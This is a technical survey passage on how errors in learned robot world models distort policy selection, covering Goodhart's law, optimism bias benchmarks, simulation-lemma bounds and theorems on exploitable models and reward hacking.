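Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link to the goal. The fifty checkpoints are an example of the regressional form, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right correction. Here the correction is to shrink the scores toward their mean, but the developer would need to know how much the biases vary and can't work that out from the scores alone. Scores with a standard deviation of 8.6 points could come from true performance with a standard deviation of 5 points and biases with a standard deviation of 7, or from true performance with a standard deviation of 8.6 points and no bias.

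In the extremal form, selection pushes candidates into conditions where the relationship between predicted and real performance no longer holds. A driving world model trained on ordinary traffic may predict cornering well at the recorded speeds. If a developer selects for short travel times, the winning policy may corner faster than any recorded car, and the tyres may slide where the model predicts grip. The arm that drops everything at full speed is another example.

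The causal form of Goodhart's law arises when a developer changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. In recordings of human drivers, smooth rides tend to be safe because attentive drivers produce both smoothness and safety. If a judge rewards smoothness, a developer can raise the score by limiting how hard the car can brake, even though this makes the car more dangerous.

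The adversarial form involves another person whose aim differs from the evaluator's. For example, a company might rank robot policies on a public leaderboard using a world model that anyone can download. An entrant who wants first place could then search for movements that the model wrongly renders as successes and submit a policy that makes them.

### Rare, large errors

The harm from selection depends on both the spread and the shape of the error distribution. When biases follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that a very high score usually also indicates a better policy. Testing more candidates therefore keeps helping.

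A different evaluator might score 98% of policies exactly and give the other 2% a score of 100% regardless of their ability. Perhaps those policies make a movement that the world model always renders as a successful grasp. If one of them is among the candidates, it wins, and its true rate is 60% on average, no better than a random pick. The table shows the winner's average true rate under each evaluator with unlimited rollouts.

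| Candidates | Bell-curve biases | Rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.5% | 64.1% |
| 200 | 68.0% | 60.2% |

When an evaluator's errors are rare but large, increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 200 eliminates almost all the benefit of selection. Yet this evaluator looks better on the usual measures than the one with bell-curve biases. Its errors have a standard deviation of 5.6 points rather than 7, and its scores have a correlation of 0.66 with true success rather than 0.58. A developer who compares its scores with real results on ten random checkpoints has an 82% chance of drawing no misjudged policies and seeing perfect agreement.

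Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, while studying reward models for chatbots. They consider a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and keep only candidates that score above a threshold. If the true value has no upper limit and the error has a light enough tail, meaning that the probability of large errors falls off very fast, the average true value of the selected candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, this average falls back to what it was without selection, because very high scores then come almost entirely from error.

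Success rates can't exceed 100%, so strictly their errors have no heavy tail. But Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded error can still behave like a heavy-tailed one if it gets large enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers a true value between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. The error's spread is only 1/256 of the true value's, and the correlation between score and true value is above 0.9999. Yet as selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected candidates rises at first and then drops to the average for all candidates.

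These results assume that the error is unrelated to the true value. If the worst candidates tend to receive the largest overestimates, selection can do worse than choosing at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct such a case with heavy tails, in which the average true value falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. A world model could produce a similar result if erratic policies were the most likely to make movements that it predicts incorrectly.

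### A narrow range of candidates

Even with bell-curve errors, an evaluator's correlation with real success depends on which policies the developer compares. When error and true value are independent, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the correlation as

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true values. Suppose that the errors have a standard deviation of 6 points. Among policies whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and the correlation is about 0.96. Among checkpoints with a standard deviation of 3 points, $\varepsilon$ is 2 and the correlation is about 0.45. For normally distributed values, the evaluator would put a random pair in the right order 91% of the time in the varied group and 65% of the time among the checkpoints.

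The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, and only the range of candidates differs.

Selection also narrows the range. If the developer keeps only the top-scoring tenth of the varied policies, the correlation falls from 0.96 across all of them to about 0.81 within that tenth. As a team discards weak policies and refines strong ones, the same world model becomes less useful for telling the remaining policies apart.

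### When bias does not affect the choice

A bias that all candidates share does not affect their ranking, so selection can work well even with a badly calibrated evaluator. Suppose a second evaluator overrates all fifty checkpoints by 20 points, plus or minus a policy-specific bias with a standard deviation of 2 points. With unlimited rollouts, the winner scores about 92% and truly achieves about 70%. That 92% is a much worse estimate of real success than the 79% from the first evaluator, whose biases average zero. But the regret is only 0.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the first evaluator.

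Song and Kim (2025), in *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection*, formalize when a wrong model still leads to the right choice. They compare several designs in one simulator whose parameters $\theta$ are estimated from limited real data. For each design, they define a favourable set of all the parameter values under which that design is best. The developer can still choose correctly with badly wrong estimates, as long as the estimates lie in the favourable set of the truly best design.

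This also helps decide whether to spend money on simulation or real data. More simulation runs show more precisely which design is best under the current parameters, while more real data bring the parameters closer to the truth. As both accumulate, the probability that Song and Kim's method assigns to the best design approaches one exponentially fast. The real data only need to rule out wrong parameter values that make another design look best, and their contribution depends on the ones that are hardest to distinguish from the true values.

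The guarantee assumes that some parameter setting describes reality exactly. A learned world model may have no such setting, in which case more recordings won't necessarily remove its bias.

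## Which policies current world models overrate and underrate

Researchers measure a world model's bias by running a set of frozen policies from matched starting states in both the world model and a reference environment. The difference between a policy's two success rates estimates the bias for that policy. Real trials are scarce, so the reference is usually a hand-written physics simulator, and most published errors are differences between two simulators.

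Four recent studies do this with newer models than WorldGym. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) each test their own world model against older ones. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven existing models. *GigaWorld-1* includes WMBench, the only benchmark of the four built entirely on real-robot recordings. LIBERO and RoboTwin, which appear in the table, are physics simulators of table-top tasks.

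| Study | Frozen policies | Rollouts | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | 8 versions of one policy | 300 per policy | LIBERO |
| Liu and colleagues | Checkpoints of three policies | 50 per checkpoint and task | LIBERO |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 50 per policy on each of 20 tasks | RoboTwin |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 50 per policy on each of 10 tasks | LIBERO |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 per task | 50 per policy on each of 2 tasks | Real humanoid robot |
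| *GigaWorld-1* | Checkpoints of one policy | 2,989 recordings, about half of them policy rollouts | Real robot |

### How two kinds of error change a score

An evaluator can turn a failure into a success or a success into a failure. Let $f$ be the share of a policy's true failures that the evaluator marks as successes, and $h$ the share of its true successes that the evaluator preserves. With unlimited rollouts, a policy with true success rate $J$ scores

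$$J + b = hJ + f(1-J) = f + (h-f)J.$$

Suppose a world model counts 95% of real successes ($h$) and 40% of real failures ($f$) as successes. A policy that really succeeds 20% of the time then scores 51%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 84%. The model overrates the weak policy by 31 points and the strong one by only 4, because the weak policy has more failures that can be miscounted as successes. If $h$ is instead 75% and $f$ is 5%, the weak policy scores 19% and the strong one 61%, so the model underrates the weak policy by 1 point and the strong one by 19.

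Both evaluators shrink the gap between the policies by the factor $h-f$. If $f$ and $h$ are the same for every policy and $h$ is larger than $f$, the policies stay in the same order, but a developer needs roughly $1/(h-f)^2$ times as many rollouts to tell two of them apart, or about three times as many for the first evaluator.

The order can change when $f$ differs between policies. For example, one policy might succeed 70% of the time and fail by reaching for the wrong object, which the world model renders as a failure nine times out of ten. A second policy might succeed 60% of the time and usually fail by closing the gripper just beside the right object, which the model renders as a successful grasp seven times out of ten. If $h$ is 95% for both, the first policy scores about 70% and the second scores 85%, so selection favours the second policy because more of its failures are rendered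 as successes.

### Grasps that succeed only in the model

Several groups have found that robot world models often show success after actions that should fail. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this optimism bias and defines it as the share of failing action sequences for which the model shows the task succeeding. It produces these sequences by spoiling a successful recording in one of six ways, such as weakening the grip, releasing the object early or overshooting the approach.

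They trace the bias to the training data. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and their makers often filter out the failures. In such data, when a gripper closes near a mug, the mug nearly always rises. A world model can therefore predict the next frames well from the scene alone and give little weight to the gripper's exact position. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that each recorded scene usually comes with only one sequence of actions. A model can fit that recording perfectly without learning what a different action in the same scene would have done.

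When a policy acts on the generated frames, a mistake in them affects what it does next. Liu and colleagues point out that if the model shows the mug rising after a missed grasp, the policy begins to carry it. On a real robot, the same policy would see an empty gripper. A careless policy scores higher as a result, while a policy that is good at noticing a missed grasp and trying again gets no credit for that skill, because it never sees the miss.

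Xu and colleagues measured the problem in Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future frames and a value for how well the task will turn out. They altered successful demonstrations and ran each altered sequence in LIBERO to see whether it still worked. For each of LIBERO's four task suites, the table shows how often the model gave a value above 0.5 to sequences that failed and to sequences that succeeded, before and after a repair described below.

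| Task suite | Failures above 0.5 | Successes above 0.5 | Failures, after repair | Successes, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.1% | 69.5% | 30.2% | 62.0% |
| Spatial | 65.7% | 63.4% | 47.7% | 65.0% |
| Object | 54.6% | 42.6% | 37.4% | 40.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

On the Goal suite, the original model gave a high value to 79% of failures but only 70% of successes. On LIBERO-10, whose tasks are longer, it gave almost everything a low value, probably because the values it learns from shrink with the number of steps remaining, so few sequences reach the threshold for a high value. The model was therefore optimistic on three suites and pessimistic on LIBERO-10. On all four, the chance that a successful sequence received a higher value than a failed one was close to 50%, which means the model's values barely depended on whether the actions worked.

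It is harder to tell how common the problem is in other models. Yang and colleagues report that optimism bias is pervasive across twelve model configurations and that larger models don't reliably follow actions better. Their pilot study's table gives rates of 15% to 50% for four models, but the text gives 62.1% for a model that the table lists at 35.7%, so the rates for individual models are not dependable. They also warn that a low rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model whose videos are too distorted to show a recognisable success will rarely show a false one.

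These tests use altered recordings rather than real policies, so they estimate something like $f$ but do not rank policies. A real policy may also fail differently from a deliberately spoiled demonstration.

### When weak checkpoints look good

Liu and colleagues tested whether the same error affects comparisons between policies. They ran checkpoints of three policies in LIBERO and in several world models, including the previously published Ctrl-World and their own model before they corrected its physics. For the main policy, both of these models overestimated success, "especially for weaker checkpoints", and so understated the gaps between checkpoints. The formula gives this pattern when $f$ is high. In a checkpoint sweep, this error would make an undertrained policy look almost as good as a fully trained one.

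On a task with a stove, for example, one checkpoint of a policy called π0 succeeded in 42% of simulator runs. The uncorrected model estimated its success rate at 58%, and Ctrl-World estimated it at 54%. The corrected model's estimate was 50%, which is closer but still too high.

They also tested whether one fixed policy could still pick up a bowl after they moved it outside the range of positions in the world model's training data. In one task, the policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 68% to zero. In the uncorrected model it fell from 60% to 36%, about a third of the drop in the simulator. At that rate, a developer would need about eight times as many rollouts as in the simulator to detect a given difference in performance. In the corrected model, the success rate fell from 64% to 4%. Each figure comes from only 25 starting states, so errors of about ten points could be chance,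 but the gap between 36% and zero is too large for that.

Across all combinations of task and checkpoint, the correlation with the simulator for π0 was 0.82 for the uncorrected model, 0.89 for Ctrl-World and 0.96 for the corrected model. For π0.5, a newer policy, the correlations were 0.53, 0.68 and 0.91. Because these figures pool easy and hard tasks, a model can raise them by predicting how hard each task is, but that doesn't help a developer choose between checkpoints on the same task.

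### When strong policies look weak

Davies and colleagues found that a world model can also underrate policies. They took eight versions of the OpenVLA-OFT policy, with success rates in LIBERO from 29.3% to 85.0%. They ran each version in PrimeSim and in a reference world model, a general video generator that its publisher had adapted to the same tasks. The reference model underrated the three strongest versions by 12 to 18 percentage points.

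| LIBERO success rate | Reference model's score | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | 66.7% | −18.3 |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | −12.7 |
| 79.0% | 67.0% | −12.0 |

The world model gives the best of the three policies the lowest score, 18 points below its actual success rate. It must therefore have predicted failure for at least a fifth of that policy's successes, and for more if it also predicted success for some of its failures. Davies and colleagues argue that a world model that underrates good policies has limited use for choosing checkpoints.

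In this test, though, a developer who picked the policy the model scored highest would have chosen the 82% policy, only three percentage points below the best. The model's rank correlation with LIBERO across the eight policies was 0.90, which is only possible if these three policies were also the model's top three, so a developer who kept its top three for further testing would still have had the best one.

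PrimeSim itself did much better, putting all eight policies in the right order with a correlation of 0.99, a mean error of 2.8 points and no error above 7. This is the most favourable result among these studies. The correct order of the top three policies may be partly luck, because they are only three points apart and the standard error of such a difference over 300 starts is also about three points. Both environments used the same 300 starts, which makes agreement more likely but doesn't establish which policy would do best from new ones.

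The eight policies also differ far more from one another than neighbouring checkpoints do. If the true rates of a set of checkpoints had a standard deviation of 3 points, errors of the same size would lower the correlation from 0.99 to about 0.65.

### Right order, wrong failures

Zhang and colleagues set a harder test by comparing policies within each task. They ran five policies on twenty RoboTwin tasks and, for each task, calculated the correlation between simulated and reference success rates. They also ran the reference simulator again from the same starting scenes to see how much agreement is possible given random variation between runs. People then labelled each failure by type (a wrong plan or a badly executed movement) and by the stage of the task where it happened.

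| Evaluator | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages | Error in failure-type rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference simulator, second run | 0.94 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 15.9 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 18.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.10 | 17.1 |
| A2World | 0.04 | −0.06 | 21.1 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.05 | 23.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 33.5 |
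| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 | 22.4 |

Only DW05 would have helped much in choosing a policy for a single task. DreamDojo's scores tended to favour the worse policies. Sampling noise can't explain results this poor, since the second run of the simulator reached 0.94 with the same number of rollouts. Averaging over twenty tasks might still give a better overall ranking, as it did for WorldGym, where errors in opposite directions largely cancelled, but an overall ranking is less useful to the many developers who want a policy for one job.

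Even DW05 gave almost no information about where different policies fail. In one task, the policy FastWAM has to arrange blocks by size. In the reference simulator, it failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the rates were 6% and 46%. A team that relied on DreamDojo's videos would work on placing, even though the policy fails more often at grasping.

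A correct score is also less trustworthy when the world model predicts the wrong kinds of failure. If the model leaves out half of a policy's missed grasps and adds an equal number of dropped objects, the total number of failures is still correct for that policy. But a later version that grasps better would improve less in the model than in reality, and one that holds objects more firmly might improve more.

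World models can also underrate policies. In a LIBERO task that involves putting a can of soup in a basket, three policies failed to grasp the can in 18%, 36% and 26% of reference runs. In DreamDojo's rollouts, the same policies failed to grasp it 100%, 100% and 98% of the time. A world model can't help choose between policies if it predicts that all of them will fail or that all of them will succeed.

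Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy much less reliable. In one case, a policy always succeeded at adjusting a bottle turned by 60 degrees and always failed when it was turned by 80. The policy's success rate rose in four of the seven world models, stayed the same in one, and fell by only 20 points in the other two. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the changes in success rate in the world models were smaller than the reference change.

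The reference changes come from fresh runs made after the pairs were chosen, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate them. But all the pairs lie where the simulator's success rate changes sharply, so a model that placed the same drop at 85 degrees would show no change between 60 and 80. The 95% figure therefore exaggerates how insensitive the models are in general, though it does show that a developer can't rely on them to find the point at which a policy stops working.

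### What frozen policies leave untested

These comparisons include few policies. With three policies, a random ranking is correct one time in six. Eight policies are enough to rule out chance as an explanation for PrimeSim's ranking, but only a handful of pairs among them are close in performance, and choosing the best checkpoint in a sweep depends on ranking such pairs correctly.

The researchers also picked the policies without looking at the evaluator's scores. This is the right way to measure average bias, but it is a poor guide to the error for the top scorer out of two hundred, because a handful of random policies will usually miss rare, large errors. A direct test would score a large set of similar checkpoints, run the highest-scoring ones and a random sample in the reference environment, and compare how far each group's success rate falls short of its score. Davies and colleagues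 and Liu and colleagues come closest when they check policies trained inside their models, though such training is a different and stronger form of selection.

None of these four studies includes a driving policy. Rare and serious driving failures, such as reacting late to another driver, have little in common with a missed grasp, so world models may not err in the same direction when they rate driving policies.

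### Teaching a world model to show failure

Xu and colleagues repaired their models by training them further on examples of different actions in the same scene, without changing the models' design. To make these examples, they kept the first part of a successful demonstration, altered the rest by increasing amounts, and ran every version to learn its outcome. They trained on both the versions that failed and those that still succeeded.

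The altered examples came from the Goal suite, and the benefit was largest there. The share of failures given a high value fell from 79% to 30%, while the share of successes given one fell much less, from 70% to 62%. Three other training runs of the same method improved less, and the average over all four was 38%. The repair carried over partly to the Spatial and Object suites and hardly at all to LIBERO-10. On a real robot arm moving a cup, a model trained further on successes alone gave predictions closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts. The repair reduced this to 10, and to 12 in a second repaired copy.

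Adding ordinary failures worked much less well. When Xu and colleagues replaced the altered demonstrations with the same number of failures from new policy runs, the average difference in value between successful and failed sequences fell from 0.124 to 0.014. Failed recordings may teach a model which scenes tend to go badly without teaching it which actions cause the failures.

Liu and colleagues gained more from policy recordings, using a different model and training method. They trained their world model on successful and failed policy runs and made it continue from its own generated frames, as it must during an evaluation. This cut the share of pairs in which a failed sequence outranked a successful one from 29% to 21%. They then added a second network that compares several seconds of generated video with the real outcome of the same actions, and trained the world model to reduce the difference,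 which lowered the share to 15%. The longer comparison helps because a failed grasp often looks like a successful one until the arm lifts.

Running thousands of failing actions takes time, and on a real robot it can break things. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids running them by judging the generated video on its own. People labelled about 45,000 videos for visible defects, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. A network trained on those labels then scored the world model's videos for altered actions, and reinforcement learning trained the model to generate videos with fewer defects. On 160 test cases with altered actions, the share with a faulty interaction fell from 48% to 6%. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method, with one reward for following the commanded motion and another for physical plausibility.

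A plausible video can still show the wrong outcome. If a cup slips realistically from the gripper when the real grasp would have held, the error can't be detected from the video alone. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues' model already followed altered arm movements more accurately than the four older models in the comparison, yet nearly half of its videos contained a faulty interaction. The two older models with the fewest faulty interactions, GE-Sim 2.0 at 7.5% and DreamDojo at 16%, reached correlations of only 0.26 and −0.31 when Zhang and colleagues used them to compare policies. The robots and tasks differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but realistic-looking contact is evidently not enough for a good ranking.

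### Which properties go with a reliable evaluator

For WMBench, *GigaWorld-1* collected generated rollouts from more than 100 entrants in a public competition. The 324,000 rollouts it reports are short segments, and 20 to 30 of them make up one episode, so the total is about 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. Annotators compared each generated episode with the real one and scored it from 0 to 3, giving a 2 or 3 only if it ended in the correct outcome.

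Some automatic measures of video quality agree closely with these scores. How recognisable objects stay from frame to frame had a correlation of 0.88 with the scores, and how plausible the perspective looks had 0.86. Background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45, because a model that ignores every action and generates a still picture has a perfectly steady background. A general vision-language model's ratings of the physical contact barely correlated with the scores, at −0.11. The high correlations are partly due to the scoring method, since annotators gave an extra point for good visual quality whether or not the outcome was right.

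The way actions were fed into the model strongly affected how well the generated arm followed the real path. Supplying them as a list of numbers through the network's attention layers scored 0.162, barely better than the 0.158 with no action input (higher is better). Drawing the intended movement as an image aligned with the camera view and feeding it in with the video raised the score to 0.353. Over 40 seconds, even models that started with good frames drifted until objects changed identity or the camera view shifted. Keeping the first frame and a summary of the later ones in memory reduced this drift.

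These choices went into the GigaWorld-1 model. Its reported 14.9% advantage over a strong general video model is an average over six measures of video quality, not a gain in ranking policies. The team also compared success rates in the model with those on a real robot for four tasks. Competition models often overestimated success, while GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real rates, though its predictions about contact were still somewhat optimistic. Because this comparison is between tasks, it can show a developer which tasks look too easy in the model, but it doesn't test whether the model would pick the best checkpoint for any of them.

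## When an imperfect model can reverse a ranking: the theory

The measurements so far concern particular world models and policies. Theorists ask more generally how wrong a policy's score can be, and whether two policies can swap ranks, if a model's one-step predictions are wrong by at most a known amount. They usually start from the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on how a learning agent should explore.

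### The simulation lemma

Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps and pays a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so that $J(\pi)$ is a policy's expected total. After each action, reality and the world model both assign probabilities to the possible next states. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of that probability that the model puts in the wrong place, known as the total variation distance. If a held cup never slips in reality but slips on 1% of steps in the model, $\delta$ is 0.01. When the model's rewards are correct, the lemma gives, for every policy,

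$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; \delta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

A mistake at the first step can lose up to all the reward from the remaining $H-1$ steps, a mistake at the second step can lose up to all the reward from the remaining $H-2$, and so on. Adding these losses gives the formula, so the bound grows with the square of the horizon.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why this is too pessimistic for long tasks. The sum assumes that the model misplaces a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, which beyond 100 steps adds up to more than all of it. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability that model and reality still place on the same states. At least a share $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps, and the bound becomes

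$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; H - \frac{1-(1-\delta)^H}{\delta}.$$

No smaller bound can hold for every task. For example, the robot might earn 1 for each step that it holds the cup and be unable to pick the cup up again after dropping it. If the robot never drops the cup, its true total over 100 steps is 100. A model with a 1% chance of dropping the cup at each step predicts a total of about 63, and the difference is exactly the bound.

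Robot evaluations usually count success once, at the end. In that case, the overlap argument bounds the error in the success rate by $1-(1-\delta)^H$. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) uses a bound of the same form for learned models of networks. The table shows all three bounds for a one-step error of 1%. The first two are given as a share of the largest possible total reward.

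| Steps | Original lemma | Tight bound | Pass-or-fail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 4.4% | 9.6 points |
| 40 | 19.5% | 17.2% | 33.1 points |
| 100 | 49.5% | 36.6% | 63.4 points |
| 400 | 199.5% | 75.4% | 98.2 points |

At 400 steps the original lemma allows an error twice the largest possible reward, so it rules out nothing. The tight bound isn't much more useful. As *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) points out, sharper analysis can't tighten the bound further, so any improvement has to come from the model's training objective.

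For ranking, the bound doubles, because the model might underrate the better policy and overrate the worse one. A correct ranking of two policies is guaranteed only if their true success rates differ by more than $2(1-(1-\delta)^H)$. Over the roughly 40 frames of a WorldGym rollout, a one-step error of 1% would require a gap of 66 points. OpenVLA's lead was 50 points, so at that error rate the bound would not have guaranteed even that ranking, which WorldGym got right. To guarantee the ranking for a lead of five points over 40 steps, the one-step error would have to be below about 0.06%.

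### A reversal with two policies

The bound may be far above the error of a typical model, but small errors can still reverse a ranking. Suppose a robot must carry a cup for 40 steps without dropping it. Policy A holds the cup by the handle, which never slips, and policy B holds it by the rim, which slips on 1% of steps. A learned model swaps the two slip rates.

| Policy | Real success rate | World-model score |
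|---|---|---|
| A (handle) | 100% | 67% |
| B (rim) | 67% | 100% |

The model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step, but a developer who trusts it picks the policy that is 33 points worse. Running more rollouts makes this wrong choice more certain.

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small one-step error can reverse a ranking, and that a model with the largest possible error, $\delta = 1$, can still give every policy its exact value. For example, a video model that always renders the table in slightly the wrong shade of brown never predicts the right next frame, so its $\delta$ is 1. Every score is still correct if neither the policies nor the judge reacts to the shade.

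What counts is how much each mistake changes the predicted outcome, and how often a policy gets into the situation where the model makes it. An exact formula expresses this. Let $\hat V_t(s)$ be the policy's chance of success in the model from state $s$ at step $t$ onwards. Take the states $s_t$ that the policy reaches in real runs, and compare the real next state with the model's prediction $\hat s_{t+1}$ from the same state and action. If the judge is right, the model bias is

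$$b(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} E\big[\hat V_{t+1}(\hat s_{t+1}) - \hat V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big].$$

For example, a gripper might close just beside a carrot, and the model might show the carrot in the gripper 30% of the time. If the policy succeeds in the model 90% of the time with the carrot in hand and 20% of the time without it, the model's error raises the expected success rate after a miss by 21 percentage points. A policy that misses this way in half of its trials gains about 10 points overall, and one that misses in a tenth gains about 2.

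Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, subtract this kind of formula for one policy from the same formula for another. Their bound on the error in the gap has a part for how much the model's mistakes differ between the two policies and a part for how differently the policies spend their time. It can be small even when both scores are far off. The same reasoning limits the regret. If $w$ has the highest score and $t$ is truly best, then with unlimited rollouts $\hat J(w) \ge \hat J(t)$, and therefore

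$$J(t) - J(w) \;\le\; b(w) - b(t).$$

Only the difference between two biases matters here, whereas the simulation lemma has to allow for the worst case in both.

### Exploitable models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) proves that, when the set of policies is large enough, any model that sometimes fails to tell a better policy from a worse one must also rank some worse policy above a better one.

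They call two transition models $T$ and $T'$ exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

Here $T$ can stand for reality and $T'$ for the world model. The definition depends only on whether a reversed pair exists and, despite the name, involves no optimiser.

A model is unexploitable by definition if it is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or equivalent, meaning it puts all policies in exactly the true order. The theorem is that every other model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, which means some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in its action probabilities. The set of all policies meets this condition, as do the set of policies within any fixed distance of the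 best and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so a developer can't avoid exploitability by considering only good policies.

The proof is based on small adjustments to a policy. At each policy, one direction of adjustment raises the real value fastest and another raises the model's value fastest. If the two directions differ, some adjustment raises one value and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that adjustment form a reversed pair. There are no reversed pairs only if the two directions agree everywhere in the open subset. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, directions that agree throughout the subset also agree everywhere else, and then the model's order is exactly the true one.

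### Reward hacking and finite sets

The definition copies an earlier one for reward functions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a true reward and a proxy reward hackable if some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders under the two. In a robot's evaluator, the world model may predict the wrong next state, and the judge may reward the wrong outcome.

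In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it reverses the owner's ranking by placing the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, it produces ties but no reversals among the eight possible choices of rooms.

That safety disappears when the robot can randomize its choices. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the bedroom nine times out of ten, earns 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower. With a continuous range of policies, a small change in policy can turn almost any tie into a reversal, and Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for rewards.

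For finite sets of policies, they also prove that there is always a proxy whose ranking differs from the true one without reversing any pair. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a small missing condition, which excludes a degenerate case.) World models have no such guarantee. A counterexample is a task with two states, each with one right action that earns 1. One policy always takes the right action, another always takes the wrong one, and a third is right in only one state. Whatever the model predicts about movement between the states, the first policy ranks best and the second worst. Every model therefore produces the true ranking, so there is no model whose ranking differs from it without reversing a pair.

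This gap in the theory is no cause for alarm, because even a very inaccurate model ranks the three policies in the counterexample correctly. It is still unknown which finite sets of policies allow a model that is imperfect but safe.

For every reversal caused by a wrong transition model, Bhamidipaty and colleagues can construct a wrong reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the real environment. But some reversals caused by a wrong reward function cannot be caused by a wrong transition model. For example, the reward might depend only on which button a robot presses, with two policies that each press a different button forever. A reward function that favors the wrong button reverses their ranking, but no error in the transition model can.

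### The safe horizon

Since some reversal is nearly always possible, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a weaker kind of safety that ignores small reversals. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. Adding the two margins shows that the models' errors on the two policies must total more than $2\varepsilon$. Such a reversal is therefore impossible if the simulation lemma limits each error to $\varepsilon$.

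They work with discounted rewards, in which each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, so that $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as an effective number of steps. Substituting Lobel and Parr's tight bound gives the longest effective horizon at which no such disagreement can occur:

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a one-step error of 1% and a tolerance of one step's full reward, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.1% extends it to only about 33 steps, because the horizon grows roughly as $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. By the same argument, a pass-or-fail score with a tolerance of ten points and a 1% one-step error has a safe horizon of 10 steps, a quarter of a WorldGym rollout.

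The formula is exact for the worst case, a task like the one with the two grips. Beyond the safe horizon, a large reversal is possible but not certain. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the guarantee with the actual reversals in small three-state examples, where the largest possible total reward was 10.

| One-step error $\delta$ | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
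| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The least accurate model produced a much smaller reversal than the second least accurate one. The model with an error of 0.40 avoided reversals only because it gave every policy the same value, which makes it useless for selecting among them.

### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists somewhere among infinitely many policies. The two policies might differ by a hundredth of a point, or training might never produce either of them. A shortlist of five checkpoints contains ten pairs, and the theorem doesn't establish whether any of them is reversed or how much a reversal would reduce real performance. Swapping the fourth and fifth candidates has no effect on real performance if the developer deploys only the first on the robot.

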